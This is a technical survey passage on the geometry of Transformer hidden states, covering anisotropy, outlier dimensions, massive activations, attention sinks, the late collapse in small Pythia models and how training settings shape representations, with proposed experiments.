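In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) altered query and key weights during training to test causation rather than only correlation. They trained eight-layer character-level models with five random seeds. One intervention repeatedly shrank all but the 32 strongest directions of $W_K$ and then rescaled the matrix. Others restored the original strengths of $W_K$'s directions every 100 steps, or froze $W_K$ or $W_Q$.

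| Intervention | Attention entropy | Standard deviation of scores | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19 | 4.43 | 1.207 |
| Concentrate $W_K$ in fewer directions | 2.08 | 5.41 | 1.227 |
| Restore the initial strengths in $W_K$ | 2.29 | 3.59 | 1.216 |
| Freeze $W_K$ | 2.60 | 3.21 | 1.217 |
| Freeze $W_Q$ | 2.55 | 3.59 | 1.220 |

Changing the key weights changes attention sharpness. But concentrating $W_K$ also increased the spread of the scores, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of directions from the effect of scale. It also doesn't test drift, because Gupta and colleagues describe queries and keys by the participation ratio of their covariance, which ignores the mean.

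Freezing the key weights at their random initial values made attention much flatter but raised the loss by only about 0.01, and the sharpest model in the table had the highest loss. So the pressure towards sharper attention can't be very strong, at least in these small models.

Sharp attention can also impair learning if it develops too early. Giorlandino and Goldt trained one-layer models to fill in masked words and varied the initial scale of the query and key weights. When the weights started small, attention entropy was high at first and attention patterns diversified as the model learned. When they started large, entropy fell almost to zero and the model failed to learn effectively. Training therefore favors attention to useful positions, and low entropy is often a by-product.

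The larger public models that Gupta and colleagues examined also differed from one another. Over training, keys came to occupy fewer directions in all three Pythia models, but not in GPT-2 small or the two SmolLM2 models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, but not in SmolLM2, attention entropy tended to rise and fall with a measure of how many directions the query-key products occupy.

### An experiment to separate the two accounts

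We could distinguish "drift permits sharpness" from "a demand for sharpness causes drift" by controlling either drift or sharpness while leaving the other free to change. We would use a small decoder without bias parameters or rotary embeddings, so that its mean query must come from the hidden states and $\bar q\cdot\bar k$ cancels in the softmax. We would train a standard version and two modified ones on the same data, with several seeds each.

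The first modified version subtracts a running mean from the vectors that enter the query and key projections. It leaves the values and residual connections unchanged, so hidden states can still drift, but the drift can't influence the attention weights.

The second divides each row of scores by a temperature chosen so that the row's entropy is a preset fraction of its maximum. The gradient has to pass through the choice of temperature. Multiplying all the scores in a row by a constant then has no effect on the loss, so shifting queries and keys cannot lower the loss by making attention sharper overall.

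| If this account is right | Attention can't use the drift | Sharpness is preset |
|---|---|---|
| Drift permits sharpness | attention stays flatter, or the loss is higher | hidden states drift as usual |
| A demand for sharpness causes drift | hidden states drift less | hidden states drift less |
| Neither | attention sharpens and hidden states drift as usual | hidden states drift as usual |

The first two accounts could both be right. If so, attention would stay flatter in the first version, and hidden states would drift less in both. Sharp attention might also align hidden states through its outputs, whatever made it sharp. Running the second version with both a low and a high preset entropy would test this. Measuring each head's entropy and the separate lengths of the common and individual parts at frequent checkpoints would show which change comes first.

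## Do a few extreme dimensions or learned bias terms produce the high similarity?

In several models, one to three coordinates of the hidden state account for nearly all of the average cosine similarity. This shows where most of the component shared by the hidden states lies, but not why they share it. Learned bias parameters can enlarge this component, but models without them can be just as anisotropic. The largest values in the hidden states usually occur at a few token positions, so these values barely affect the average.

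### How one coordinate can dominate

Suppose each of a hidden state's 768 coordinates varies independently from token to token with a variance of 1, and one coordinate has a mean of 30 while the others have a mean of zero. Two hidden states then have an average dot product of $30^2=900$, and each has a squared length of about $900+768=1{,}668$, so their average cosine is about $900/1{,}668\approx0.54$. Without that one coordinate, the average cosine would be zero.

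However, the cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate all the hidden states so that the common component is spread evenly over the 768 coordinates, each coordinate has a mean of about 1.08 and none stands out, but the average cosine is still 0.54. An outlier dimension with a large mean is therefore a common component that lies along one axis. To explain anisotropy, we need to explain why this component is large, but not why it lines up with an axis.

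### Outlier dimensions in trained models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine into the contributions of single coordinates:

$$\bar c=\sum_k\mathbb E\left[\frac{x_k\,y_k}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}\right].$$

They computed these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles, in four Transformers and two older models that give each word a single vector.

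| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 81% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | >99% | >99% |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% |

In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that anisotropy is an artifact of a few such coordinates rather than a property of the whole space.

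The shares somewhat overstate the outliers' effect, because outlier coordinates also make the vectors longer, which shrinks the contribution of every other coordinate. In layer 11 of GPT-2, the top three coordinates contribute about 0.52 to the average cosine, so they must account for at least 52% of the squared length. The other 765 coordinates contribute 0.12 and account for at most 48%. If we deleted the top three, the average cosine would be at least about $0.12/0.48=0.25$. This is much lower than the original 0.64, but the vectors would still be far from isotropic.

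A coordinate can also dominate through its variance. It then determines which pairs look similar, instead of raising all cosines alike as a large constant value does. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) found that, across nineteen text encoders, comparisons based on ranks or absolute differences improved more on cosine when a single coordinate held a larger share of the variance (rank correlation 0.86).

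*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the top coordinate holds 9% of the variance on average, with a range from 1% to 17% across models. Variance measures spread around the mean, so these figures don't show how much the coordinate adds to the average cosine.

Speech models have outlier dimensions too. In layer 12 of XLSR-53, Rosina Fernandez and colleagues found one coordinate with a mean of 90, while the next highest mean was 15 and the median was 0.9. They describe the gap between the top two as several orders of magnitude, but in their table the highest mean is about 3 to 10 times the second highest in every layer from 1 to 23.

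#### Where outlier dimensions come from

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) traced outlier dimensions to the parameters of layer normalisation. In multilingual BERT, coordinates 159, 327 and 757 stand out in both the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ of the normalisations after both sublayers. Disabling outlier dimensions throughout BERT damages its predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in one of the last four layers. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the cosine in the last layer hardly changed the output, so a coordinate can dominate the cosine there without mattering much to the prediction.

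*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti et al., 2022) found that the size of the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa correlates with how often a token occurs in the training data. It attributes the outliers to the skewed frequencies of words rather than to the architecture. Word frequencies can't directly explain the outliers in XLSR-53, which was trained on audio, although some sounds are also much more common than others.

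*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces outlier dimensions in the last layer of more recent language models to a simple heuristic of always favouring frequent words. When a rarer word suits the context, the other dimensions counteract the outliers. This fits the argument, based on the training loss, that final hidden states should share a component pointing towards the embeddings of common tokens. However, this explanation covers only the last layer, and anisotropy is often strong in much earlier layers.

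### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports far more extreme values than these. A hidden state of Llama-2-7B can contain a value above 2,500, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer are this extreme. They always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

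Other models differ mainly in which tokens have massive activations. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, only the first token has them. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, various punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of" also have them.

The values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues tested what the model uses them for by overwriting them once, in the layer where they first appear:

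| Llama-2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.47 | 69.0% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.9% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.8% |

Massive activations therefore act like bias parameters, because the model depends on them but a constant works just as well. They differ from outlier dimensions, which have large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues identified 10 outlier dimensions in Llama-2-7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them contained massive activations.

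### Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations usually receive a lot of attention. An attention sink is a token, most often the first, that receives much of a head's attention whatever the text is about. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *From Attention to Activation* that the first token gets 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium.

They attribute this to the softmax. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. In a decoder, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens attend to one another during training, the fifth token became the sink instead. Li and colleagues link sinks to a difference that exists before training. Attention averages several vectors at later positions but has only one at the first.

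*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how massive activations lead to attention sinks in pre-norm models. In a few early layers, the MLP greatly amplifies any token that aligns with a particular direction. Residual connections carry the result to later layers, where each normalisation turns it into a sparse, nearly constant vector. With average values from Llama-2-7B, dividing by the root mean square leaves two coordinates at about 55 and −32 and shrinks a typical one to 0.004. These tokens therefore have almost the same key in every text, and an attention head can turn them into sinks by aligning its queries with that key.

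Sinks could spread a common component to ordinary tokens, because a head that attends to the same vector everywhere acts much like a bias parameter, as Sun and colleagues describe. But *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the value vectors of sinks as close to zero, so that a head attending to a sink adds almost nothing. To the extent this is true, sinks can't align ordinary tokens directly. They would even slow rank collapse, because attention to the sink doesn't average the other tokens.

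#### From sinks to compression

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also connect massive activations to a drop in the effective rank of hidden states in the middle layers, which they call compression. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. They prove that the leading direction of the uncentred matrix holds at least a share

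$$p_1\ge\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

of the total squared length, where $\alpha$ is the mean squared cosine between the first token and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. A very long first vector is enough to make this share large, even if $\alpha$ is zero.

In six models, the first token's norm rose sharply at the same layers where the entropy of the singular values fell and attention sinks appeared. To test whether the large norm caused the other two changes, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. In some other models, the sinks persisted without the drop in entropy.

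This is strong evidence that massive activations cause the compression, but the compression is not the same as a high average cosine. They call $p_1$ "anisotropy", but they found that $\alpha R$ is small compared with $M$ in the compressed layers, so nearly all of $p_1$ comes from one token. With the values from Llama-2-7B, the first token's hidden state has a length of about 3,000, and a typical one has a length of about 20. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token then accounts for 96% of the total squared length but hardly affects the average cosine.

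### All tokens or a few positions?

The average cosine can be high only if most tokens have hidden states that point in similar directions. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the hidden states point in the same direction and the rest are spread evenly over all directions. The average cosine is then $f^2$, so 71% of the tokens must share the direction to give an average of 0.50, and 99.5% must share it to give an average of 0.99.

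Timkey and van Schijndel measured cosine similarity by token position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, first tokens from different inputs had an average cosine above 0.99, but tokens at other positions still averaged 0.62. In RoBERTa, the average at other positions was 0.56. The first token is an extreme case in these models, but tokens at other positions are also anisotropic.

Measures based on variance can give very different results. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance around the mean in the middle layers of ten models. When they left out the first position, the share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. A few later positions with massive activations could produce the Qwen result.

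An erratum to *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) makes a similar correction. It reports that excluding the start or end token raised the effective dimension of the representations. The pattern of expansion and contraction across layers remained, so the token was responsible for only part of the original result.

In some models, mainly the extreme tokens are alike. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) finds that, in the image encoders it examines, outlier tokens from different images have high cosine similarity because their largest values lie in the same coordinates, while ordinary tokens have low similarity. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that, in speech recognition systems built on language models, later sink tokens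 point in nearly the same direction as the first token from layer 2 onwards. Massive activations clearly align the tokens that have them, but the component that ordinary tokens share must have another source.

### What learned biases add

The shift $\beta$ of a layer normalisation is an obvious candidate, because it adds the same vector at every position. If the normalised vectors are otherwise evenly spread, a hidden state after post-norm has an average cosine of about

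$$\bar c\approx\frac{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2+\sum_k\gamma_k^2}$$

with other hidden states. When every scale $\gamma_k$ is 1, the coordinates of $\beta$ need a typical size of 1 to produce an average of 0.50. A single coordinate of 20 would produce 0.34 by itself. Small scales make the shift more important: if every $\gamma_k$ is 0.5, a typical size of 0.5 is enough for 0.50. Since the outlier dimensions of multilingual BERT stand out in both $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the shift may well contribute to its anisotropy.

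In GPT-2, the shift is added only to the copy of the hidden state that enters a sublayer. The attention and MLP sublayers add their output biases to the running total, and these biases are also the same for every token. Summing them from the released weights and comparing the result with the mean hidden state would show how much of the common component they supply directly.

Bias parameters can't be necessary for high similarity, because Qwen3 uses RMSNorm and has no bias parameters, but is still among the most anisotropic models that Holmström and colleagues tested.

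An MLP can produce a constant without a bias parameter. A SwiGLU unit multiplies $\mathrm{SiLU}(u)$ by a second projection $v$, and the product averages zero in an untrained network. If training makes $u$ and $v$ equal, the unit computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(u)\,u$, which is never negative and averages 1/2 when $u$ has a standard normal distribution. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* identifies this nearly quadratic behaviour as the source of massive activations. Weaker versions could give ordinary tokens a common component, but this has not been tested.

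### Removing outliers and sinks

Several groups have changed the architecture or the optimizer to prevent outliers or sinks. Their experiments would be good tests of whether outliers and sinks cause anisotropy, but the groups don't report the average cosine between unrelated hidden states.

Kaul and colleagues made two changes. The first, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}.$$

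The attention weights no longer have to sum to one, so a head can attend to nothing. The second change is an optimizer called OrthoAdam. Adam rescales the gradient of each parameter separately, which treats the model's coordinate axes differently from other directions. OrthoAdam rotates the gradients with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated space and rotates the result back.

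They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 when the coordinates of a vector follow a normal distribution and much higher when a few are extreme. For GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, they report:

| Training | Perplexity | First token gets the most attention | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.9 | 53% | 515 | 142 |
| Softmax-1 | 22.7 | 2% | 175 | 144 |
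| OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42% | 446 | 20 |
| Both | 22.8 | 2% | 10 | 7 |

Softmax-1 removes the sinks, and OrthoAdam removes most of the outliers at later tokens, with little effect on perplexity. But kurtosis depends on the choice of axes. In the example with a mean of 30 in one coordinate, the rotation lowers kurtosis from about 225 to about 3 but leaves the average cosine at 0.54. OrthoAdam may therefore have spread the common component over many coordinates without shrinking it.

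The vectors seem to have stayed long. In the 350-million-parameter model, the two changes together cut the largest values at later tokens from about 3,800 to 333. But if the 1,024 coordinates are normally distributed, a largest value of 333 still implies a vector length of about 2,000 to 3,500. It is unknown how much of that length comes from a component that all tokens share.

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the outliers to the softmax, whereas Kaul and colleagues attribute them to Adam and consider outliers and sinks unrelated. A smaller set of runs by Kaul and colleagues suggests that both matter. Kurtosis was 140 with softmax-1 and Adam, 323 with the ordinary softmax and OrthoAdam, and 3 with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam. These runs used a normalisation with one learned scale for the whole vector. With a separate scale for each coordinate, kurtosis rose to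 381 even with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, which supports the link Kovaleva and colleagues drew between outliers and normalisation parameters. Removing the linear layers' bias parameters from an otherwise standard model lowered kurtosis only from 292 to 264.

Other changes target sinks or massive activations:

- Sun and colleagues gave attention an extra learned key and value to serve as explicit biases. Models trained this way did not develop massive activations.
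- *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the attention output by a gate that depends on the query and is often close to zero. Models trained with this gate on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks.
- GPT-OSS gives each head a learned way to attend to nothing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations at its first token, and sinks in its middle layers.
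- Researchers have removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 by replacing its changing standard deviation with a constant during fine-tuning. The first token's norm then matched the others', but in GPT-2 Medium the rate of attention sinks fell only from about 55% to 45%.

The GPT-2 result shows that attention sinks don't require an unusually long first vector. It is weak evidence about anisotropy, because vectors of equal length can still point in similar directions.

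The four models in the table would allow a much better test because they share an architecture and training data and perform about equally well, but differ greatly in outliers and sinks. If outliers cause the anisotropy of ordinary tokens, the average cosine similarity at later positions should fall along with kurtosis. If the similarity stays the same, OrthoAdam has only rotated the common component away from the axes.

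## How does anisotropy develop during training, and why do the large Pythia models differ?

Late in training, the last-layer hidden states of the smallest Pythia models abruptly begin to point in similar directions, while those of the large models stay close to isotropic. The large models are an exception only in this last layer, since most of their earlier layers are anisotropic like those of other Transformers. Narrow models seem more prone to the late change, but width can't be the whole explanation, because an equally narrow model with a slightly different architecture did not undergo a similar collapse.

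### The last layer of the Pythia models

Pythia is a suite of decoder models from the research group EleutherAI, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained all of them on the same text in the same order and published checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can track how anisotropy develops at each size.

Machina and Mercer identified the large Pythia models as isotropic and concluded that anisotropic models don't develop as earlier theories predicted. Their released code computes the partition-function score and average cosine similarity. A good result on these measures shows that the vectors share only a small common component, but not that they spread evenly in all directions.

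In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) computed the average cosine similarity between hidden states in every layer of the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma models. At every model size, most layers were somewhat anisotropic, but the last layers were either nearly isotropic or highly anisotropic. Among the Pythia models, only those with 160 million parameters or fewer had an anisotropic last layer.

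In these small models, the average cosine in the last layer rose abruptly late in training, at about the point where their predictions began to get worse, a decline researchers call saturation. Pythia-160M's accuracy on the science questions in SciQ fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the end of training. The 410M model's loss also rose late in training, but its last layer didn't become highly anisotropic, so the two changes don't always occur together.

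The timing is hard to reconcile with the oldest explanation, that the loss pushes the embeddings of rare tokens away from the hidden states. That push is strongest at the start of training, when the model gives rare tokens far too much probability. A steady push could still cause an abrupt change if its effect crossed some threshold, but the theory would then need to explain the threshold and why large models never reach it.

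### What the final normalisation can hide

Machina and Mercer report that the large Pythia models optimise their final layer normalisation for isotropy. To see how a normalisation could do this, let $\bar z$ be the mean of the normalised vectors before the learned scale and shift. The mean of the model's final hidden states is then

$$\bar h=\gamma\odot\bar z+\beta .$$

The shift can cancel the common component exactly by taking the value $-\gamma\odot\bar z$, or the scale can shrink the coordinates in which $\bar z$ is large. In the earlier example, 768 coordinates each have a variance of 1, one of them has a mean of 30, and the average cosine is 0.54. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 for that coordinate and 1 for the others, the average cosine after the normalisation is 0.01.

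Isotropy after the final normalisation is therefore almost no evidence that the layer just below it is isotropic, let alone the middle of the network. Godey and colleagues found that most layers were anisotropic regardless of model size, and the Pythia model in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* had an average cosine of about 0.8 before its last layer. So the large Pythia models are counterexamples to the claim that every Transformer's output is anisotropic, but they are poor evidence against an explanation of anisotropy in the middle layers.

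Even their output can't be perfectly isotropic, because a model without an output bias, such as Pythia, needs a common component in its final hidden states to favour common tokens. That component can be small, though. For two tokens $w$ and $v$, averaging the difference in log-probability over contexts gives

$$\mathbb E[\log p_w]-\mathbb E[\log p_v]=(u_w-u_v)\cdot\bar h .$$

If the hidden states have length 50 and an average cosine of 0.01, $\bar h$ is about 5 long. Two tokens whose output embeddings differ by 2 units in the direction of $\bar h$ then differ by 10 in average log-probability, which makes one about 22,000 times as likely as the other in a typical context. A model can therefore encode word frequencies with a common component too small to make its hidden states point in similar directions, provided its output embeddings are long enough along $\bar h$.

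Every Pythia model has a final normalisation. The normalisation explains how a model can produce an isotropic output even when its layers are anisotropic, but it doesn't explain why the small models don't.

### Does width explain the difference?

All the Pythia models share self-attention, the same training text with the same word frequencies, and separate input and output embeddings, so none of these alone can explain why small and large models differ. Models of different sizes differ in the width of their hidden states, their number of layers and attention heads, and their learning rate, which EleutherAI lowered for larger models.

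Godey and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' width. The logits for all possible contexts form a matrix with one row per context and one column per token. Each logit is a dot product of two vectors with $d$ coordinates, so the matrix has a rank of at most $d$, and a narrow model can't represent predictions that need a higher rank. This limit is known as the softmax bottleneck. To find the rank at which it affects performance, they froze the hidden states of several models and trained new output matrices of restricted rank. Performance became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. This threshold lies between the widths of Pythia-160M (768) and Pythia-410M (1,024), which is also where the last layer's behavior changes.

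Godey and colleagues also tracked the singular values of the output matrix during training. In small models, the values gradually became almost equal, until one abruptly grew much larger than the rest. Perhaps the model first uses all its directions as fully as it can and then loses some of that variety. They hypothesise that the directions that dominate after this collapse encode token frequency.

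However, width only partly explains the late change. A model's width stays the same throughout training, so something else must determine when the collapse occurs. Models of the same width can also differ in anisotropy. The smallest GPT-2 and OPT-125M both have 768 dimensions, but only GPT-2 has a strongly anisotropic last layer.

Kulkarni and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained a 14-million-parameter model, OLMo-14M, with the configuration of Pythia-14M and one architectural difference. In a Pythia layer, the attention and MLP sublayers both read the same incoming vector,

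$$x\leftarrow x+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x))+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x)),$$

while in OLMo-14M the MLP reads the result of the attention sublayer, as in most Transformers. Late in training, Pythia-14M's loss rose and the effective rank of its output matrix dropped sharply. Neither happened in OLMo-14M. A second version of OLMo-14M, which they trained on less text in smaller batches, did end up with a low effective rank, but the rank fell gradually and the loss kept its level.

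Narrow hidden states therefore aren't enough to cause the collapse. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel arrangement of the sublayers, but the large Pythia models have that arrangement too, so it could matter only in small models. Their comparison also covers only the output matrix, so we would need the average cosine of OLMo-14M's hidden states, before and after the final normalisation, to know whether its last layer stayed isotropic as well.

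### Expansion and compression

Over a whole training run, the spread of the hidden states first widens and then narrows. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, showed this with the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the data occupy in a small neighbourhood. For each hidden state, they found the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its two nearest neighbours and computed $\mu=r_2/r_1$. If the points lie on a surface of dimension $d$, the proportion of ratios above $\mu$ is

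$$1-F(\mu)=\mu^{-d}.$$

The second-nearest neighbour is at least twice as far away as the nearest for half of all points on a line, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions, because volume grows much faster with distance there. In $d$ dimensions, the fraction of points whose ratio of second to first neighbour distance exceeds $\mu$ is $1-F(\mu)=\mu^{-d}$, so the slope of $-\log(1-F(\mu))$ against $\log\mu$ is $d$.

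The estimated intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply early in training and later declined across checkpoints of four BLOOM models, Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama-1.1B. Two other estimators gave similar curves. The turning points didn't match the end of the learning-rate warm-up. TinyLlama-1.1B had a higher intrinsic dimension than the BLOOM model of the same size, both at its peak and at the end of training, so the number of parameters doesn't determine intrinsic dimension.

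Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found a similar sequence in the effective rank of the covariance. They used the last token's hidden state in the last layer of Pythia and OLMo 2 models and divided training into three phases:

- While the learning rate warms up, the hidden states collapse onto a few directions, and the model's output is repetitive.
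- The effective rank then grows two- to threefold, as the model learns the statistics of short phrases.
- Finally, variance concentrates along the leading directions again, while accuracy on questions that need longer context keeps improving.

The same phases appeared in intermediate layers. The pattern can vary, since OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion and compression later in its run. Training after the main run also changes the rank. Fine-tuning on example answers or human preferences expanded the representation, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers compressed it.

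The large Pythia models go through a phase of compression but still count as isotropic. The two are compatible because compression describes the spread around the mean, and a common component affects neither the intrinsic dimension nor the covariance. We therefore can't tell from these curves when the common component appears.

Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in small mathematical models. This required the usual training loss, very uneven token frequencies and hidden states with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. The last two conditions are also suspected causes of the collapse in the small Pythia models, but in the mathematical models they explain how the variance becomes concentrated, not why unrelated tokens point the same way.

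### Why decoders peak in the middle

Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured anisotropy in each layer, as the leading direction's share of the variance around the mean. In decoders, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon, this share was highest in the middle layers. In the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, it varied little between layers. During the training of BLOOM-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the share grew and then levelled off.

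The peak in the middle layers looks different from the profile of average cosine, which Ethayarajh found to be highest in the last layer of GPT-2, for example. Massive activations could produce the peak because they appear in an early layer, largely vanish near the end, and can give one direction nearly all the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in Llama 3.1 8B. If so, the peak's growth over training may partly reflect the development of massive activations. Excluding the first position at every checkpoint would show how much of the peak and its growth comes from ordinary tokens.

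Razzhigaev and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference between encoders and decoders, but the placement of normalisation is a confounder. All three encoders are post-norm, which prevents any token's hidden state from being a hundred times as long as the others, while nearly all the decoders are pre-norm. Testing a pre-norm encoder would separate the effect of bidirectional attention from that of normalisation.

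### Do gradients favour a few directions?

Bernas and colleagues offer a geometric account of how training could create anisotropy. It starts from the observation that the input embeddings of frequent tokens move less after the warm-up. For each token, they collected the embeddings from many post-warm-up checkpoints and measured the average distance from their centre. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the correlation between this distance and the logarithm of the token's frequency was about −0.5. It was weaker in EuroBERT, a family of multilingual encoders, at about −0.2 for the 210M model and 0.1 for the 610M one. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's masked-token training and its balanced mix of languages weaken the effect.

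They interpret the movement as random variation around an ideal position. But checkpoints follow one another in time, so steady drift also counts as variation. An embedding that moves steadily along a straight line for 4 units is on average 1 unit from its average position, even without randomness. Adam makes the embeddings of rare tokens drift, so the correlation could partly reflect that drift.

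The second step assumes that, within a small region, the vectors lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A tangent direction runs along the surface, and a normal direction is perpendicular to it. Near any given point, the surface is almost flat. On a circle of radius 10, for example, moving 1 unit along the tangent line takes us only about 0.05 units away from the curve. For a small displacement of length $t$ along the surface, the normal part is roughly proportional to $t^2$.

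A linear layer's weight gradient is a sum of products of the incoming vectors and the error signals that reach the layer's output. If the inputs hardly vary in the normal directions, the gradient will usually be small in those directions, and the layer learns mainly to respond to tangent directions. Later layers then receive more information about the tangent directions, which strengthens them again. Bernas and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest for frequent tokens, which stay closest to their centres.

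This argument has two gaps. The derivation gives only upper bounds on the two parts of the gradient, which don't establish that the tangent part is larger. The link to frequent tokens is also doubtful, because a small movement between checkpoints doesn't imply a small spread between contexts. Ethayarajh found that the hidden states of very common words such as "the" and "of" vary more with context than those of most other words.

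#### The test against matched controls

To test the account, Bernas and colleagues examined ten models. For each model, layer and chosen token, they took hidden states from the first 30% of training and found their main directions of variation, as a stand-in for the tangent directions. They then formed the matrix

$$B=\sum_j\delta_j\,(x_j-\mu)^\top,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, $\mu$ is the mean of the early vectors, and $\delta_j$ is the error signal. They compared the energy of $B$ per dimension, that is, its squared size, along the chosen directions and along an equal number of directions at right angles to them. They also removed the chosen directions from $B$ and recorded how much the IsoScore\* of the gradient increased. The table gives two of the models.

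| Model and layer input | Energy ratio, early | Energy ratio, late | IsoScore\* gain, early | IsoScore\* gain, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, middle | 58.7 | 21.8 | 16.1% | 2.3% |
| OLMo-1B, last | 66.1 | 27.1 | 11.3% | 1.6% |
| EuroBERT-610M, middle | 21.3 | 2.3 | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| EuroBERT-610M, last | 20.6 | 1.6 | 22.7% | 1.1% |

Removing the control directions changed IsoScore\* by at most about 0.2% in these cases. Comparisons with 20 random sets of directions also often gave a p-value of 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 sets. The gradients concentrate along the main directions of the hidden states, especially early in training.

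Much of this would happen even if the gradients had no preference of their own. Suppose that the error signals are random, independent of the inputs, and have a mean squared length of $\sigma^2$. The expected energy along a unit vector $q$ is then

$$\mathbb E\lVert Bq\rVert^2=\sigma^2\sum_j\big((x_j-\mu)\cdot q\big)^2,$$

which is proportional to how much the hidden states vary along $q$. The chosen directions are by construction those with the most variation, so they should have far more energy than the controls. The controls match them in number but not in variance. Shuffling the error signals among the tokens would be a fairer control, because it would keep the hidden states as they are and break only their connection with the errors.

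The decline in late training probably occurs because Bernas and colleagues kept the early directions fixed, and these fit the later hidden states less well. They acknowledge this limitation but still conclude that anisotropy develops mainly early in training.

The small Pythia models don't follow that timetable, at least in the last layer, where the average cosine rises late. The tangent account also fits the results worst there. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, removing the chosen directions raised the gradient's IsoScore\* by 32% early in training but lowered it by 2.5% late, although those directions still had 15 times the energy of the controls.

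The test is about gradients rather than hidden states, and it leaves out the common component. Subtracting $\mu$ removes from the gradient the term

$$\Big(\sum_j\delta_j\Big)\mu^\top,$$

which controls how the layer's response to the shared part of its input changes. The chosen directions also describe what a layer reads, while the error signals determine where its output moves. The results therefore fit an account of how training concentrates variance along a few directions, but they leave open whether the same process makes unrelated tokens point the same way.

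### Batch size and weight decay

Training settings can change a model's geometry as much as its architecture does. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models with batches of 32 to 512 sequences and weight decay from 0.01 to 0.5. Smaller batches and weaker weight decay each lowered the effective rank of the output matrix. Batch size mattered less in the larger models, and the learning rate had little effect in models of any size.

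Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients of small batches. Adam may also contribute, because with a sixteenth of the tokens per step, many more tokens appear too rarely for it to keep a stable estimate of their gradients. Weight decay more directly limits how far the output embeddings can drift together, because it pulls each one towards the origin.

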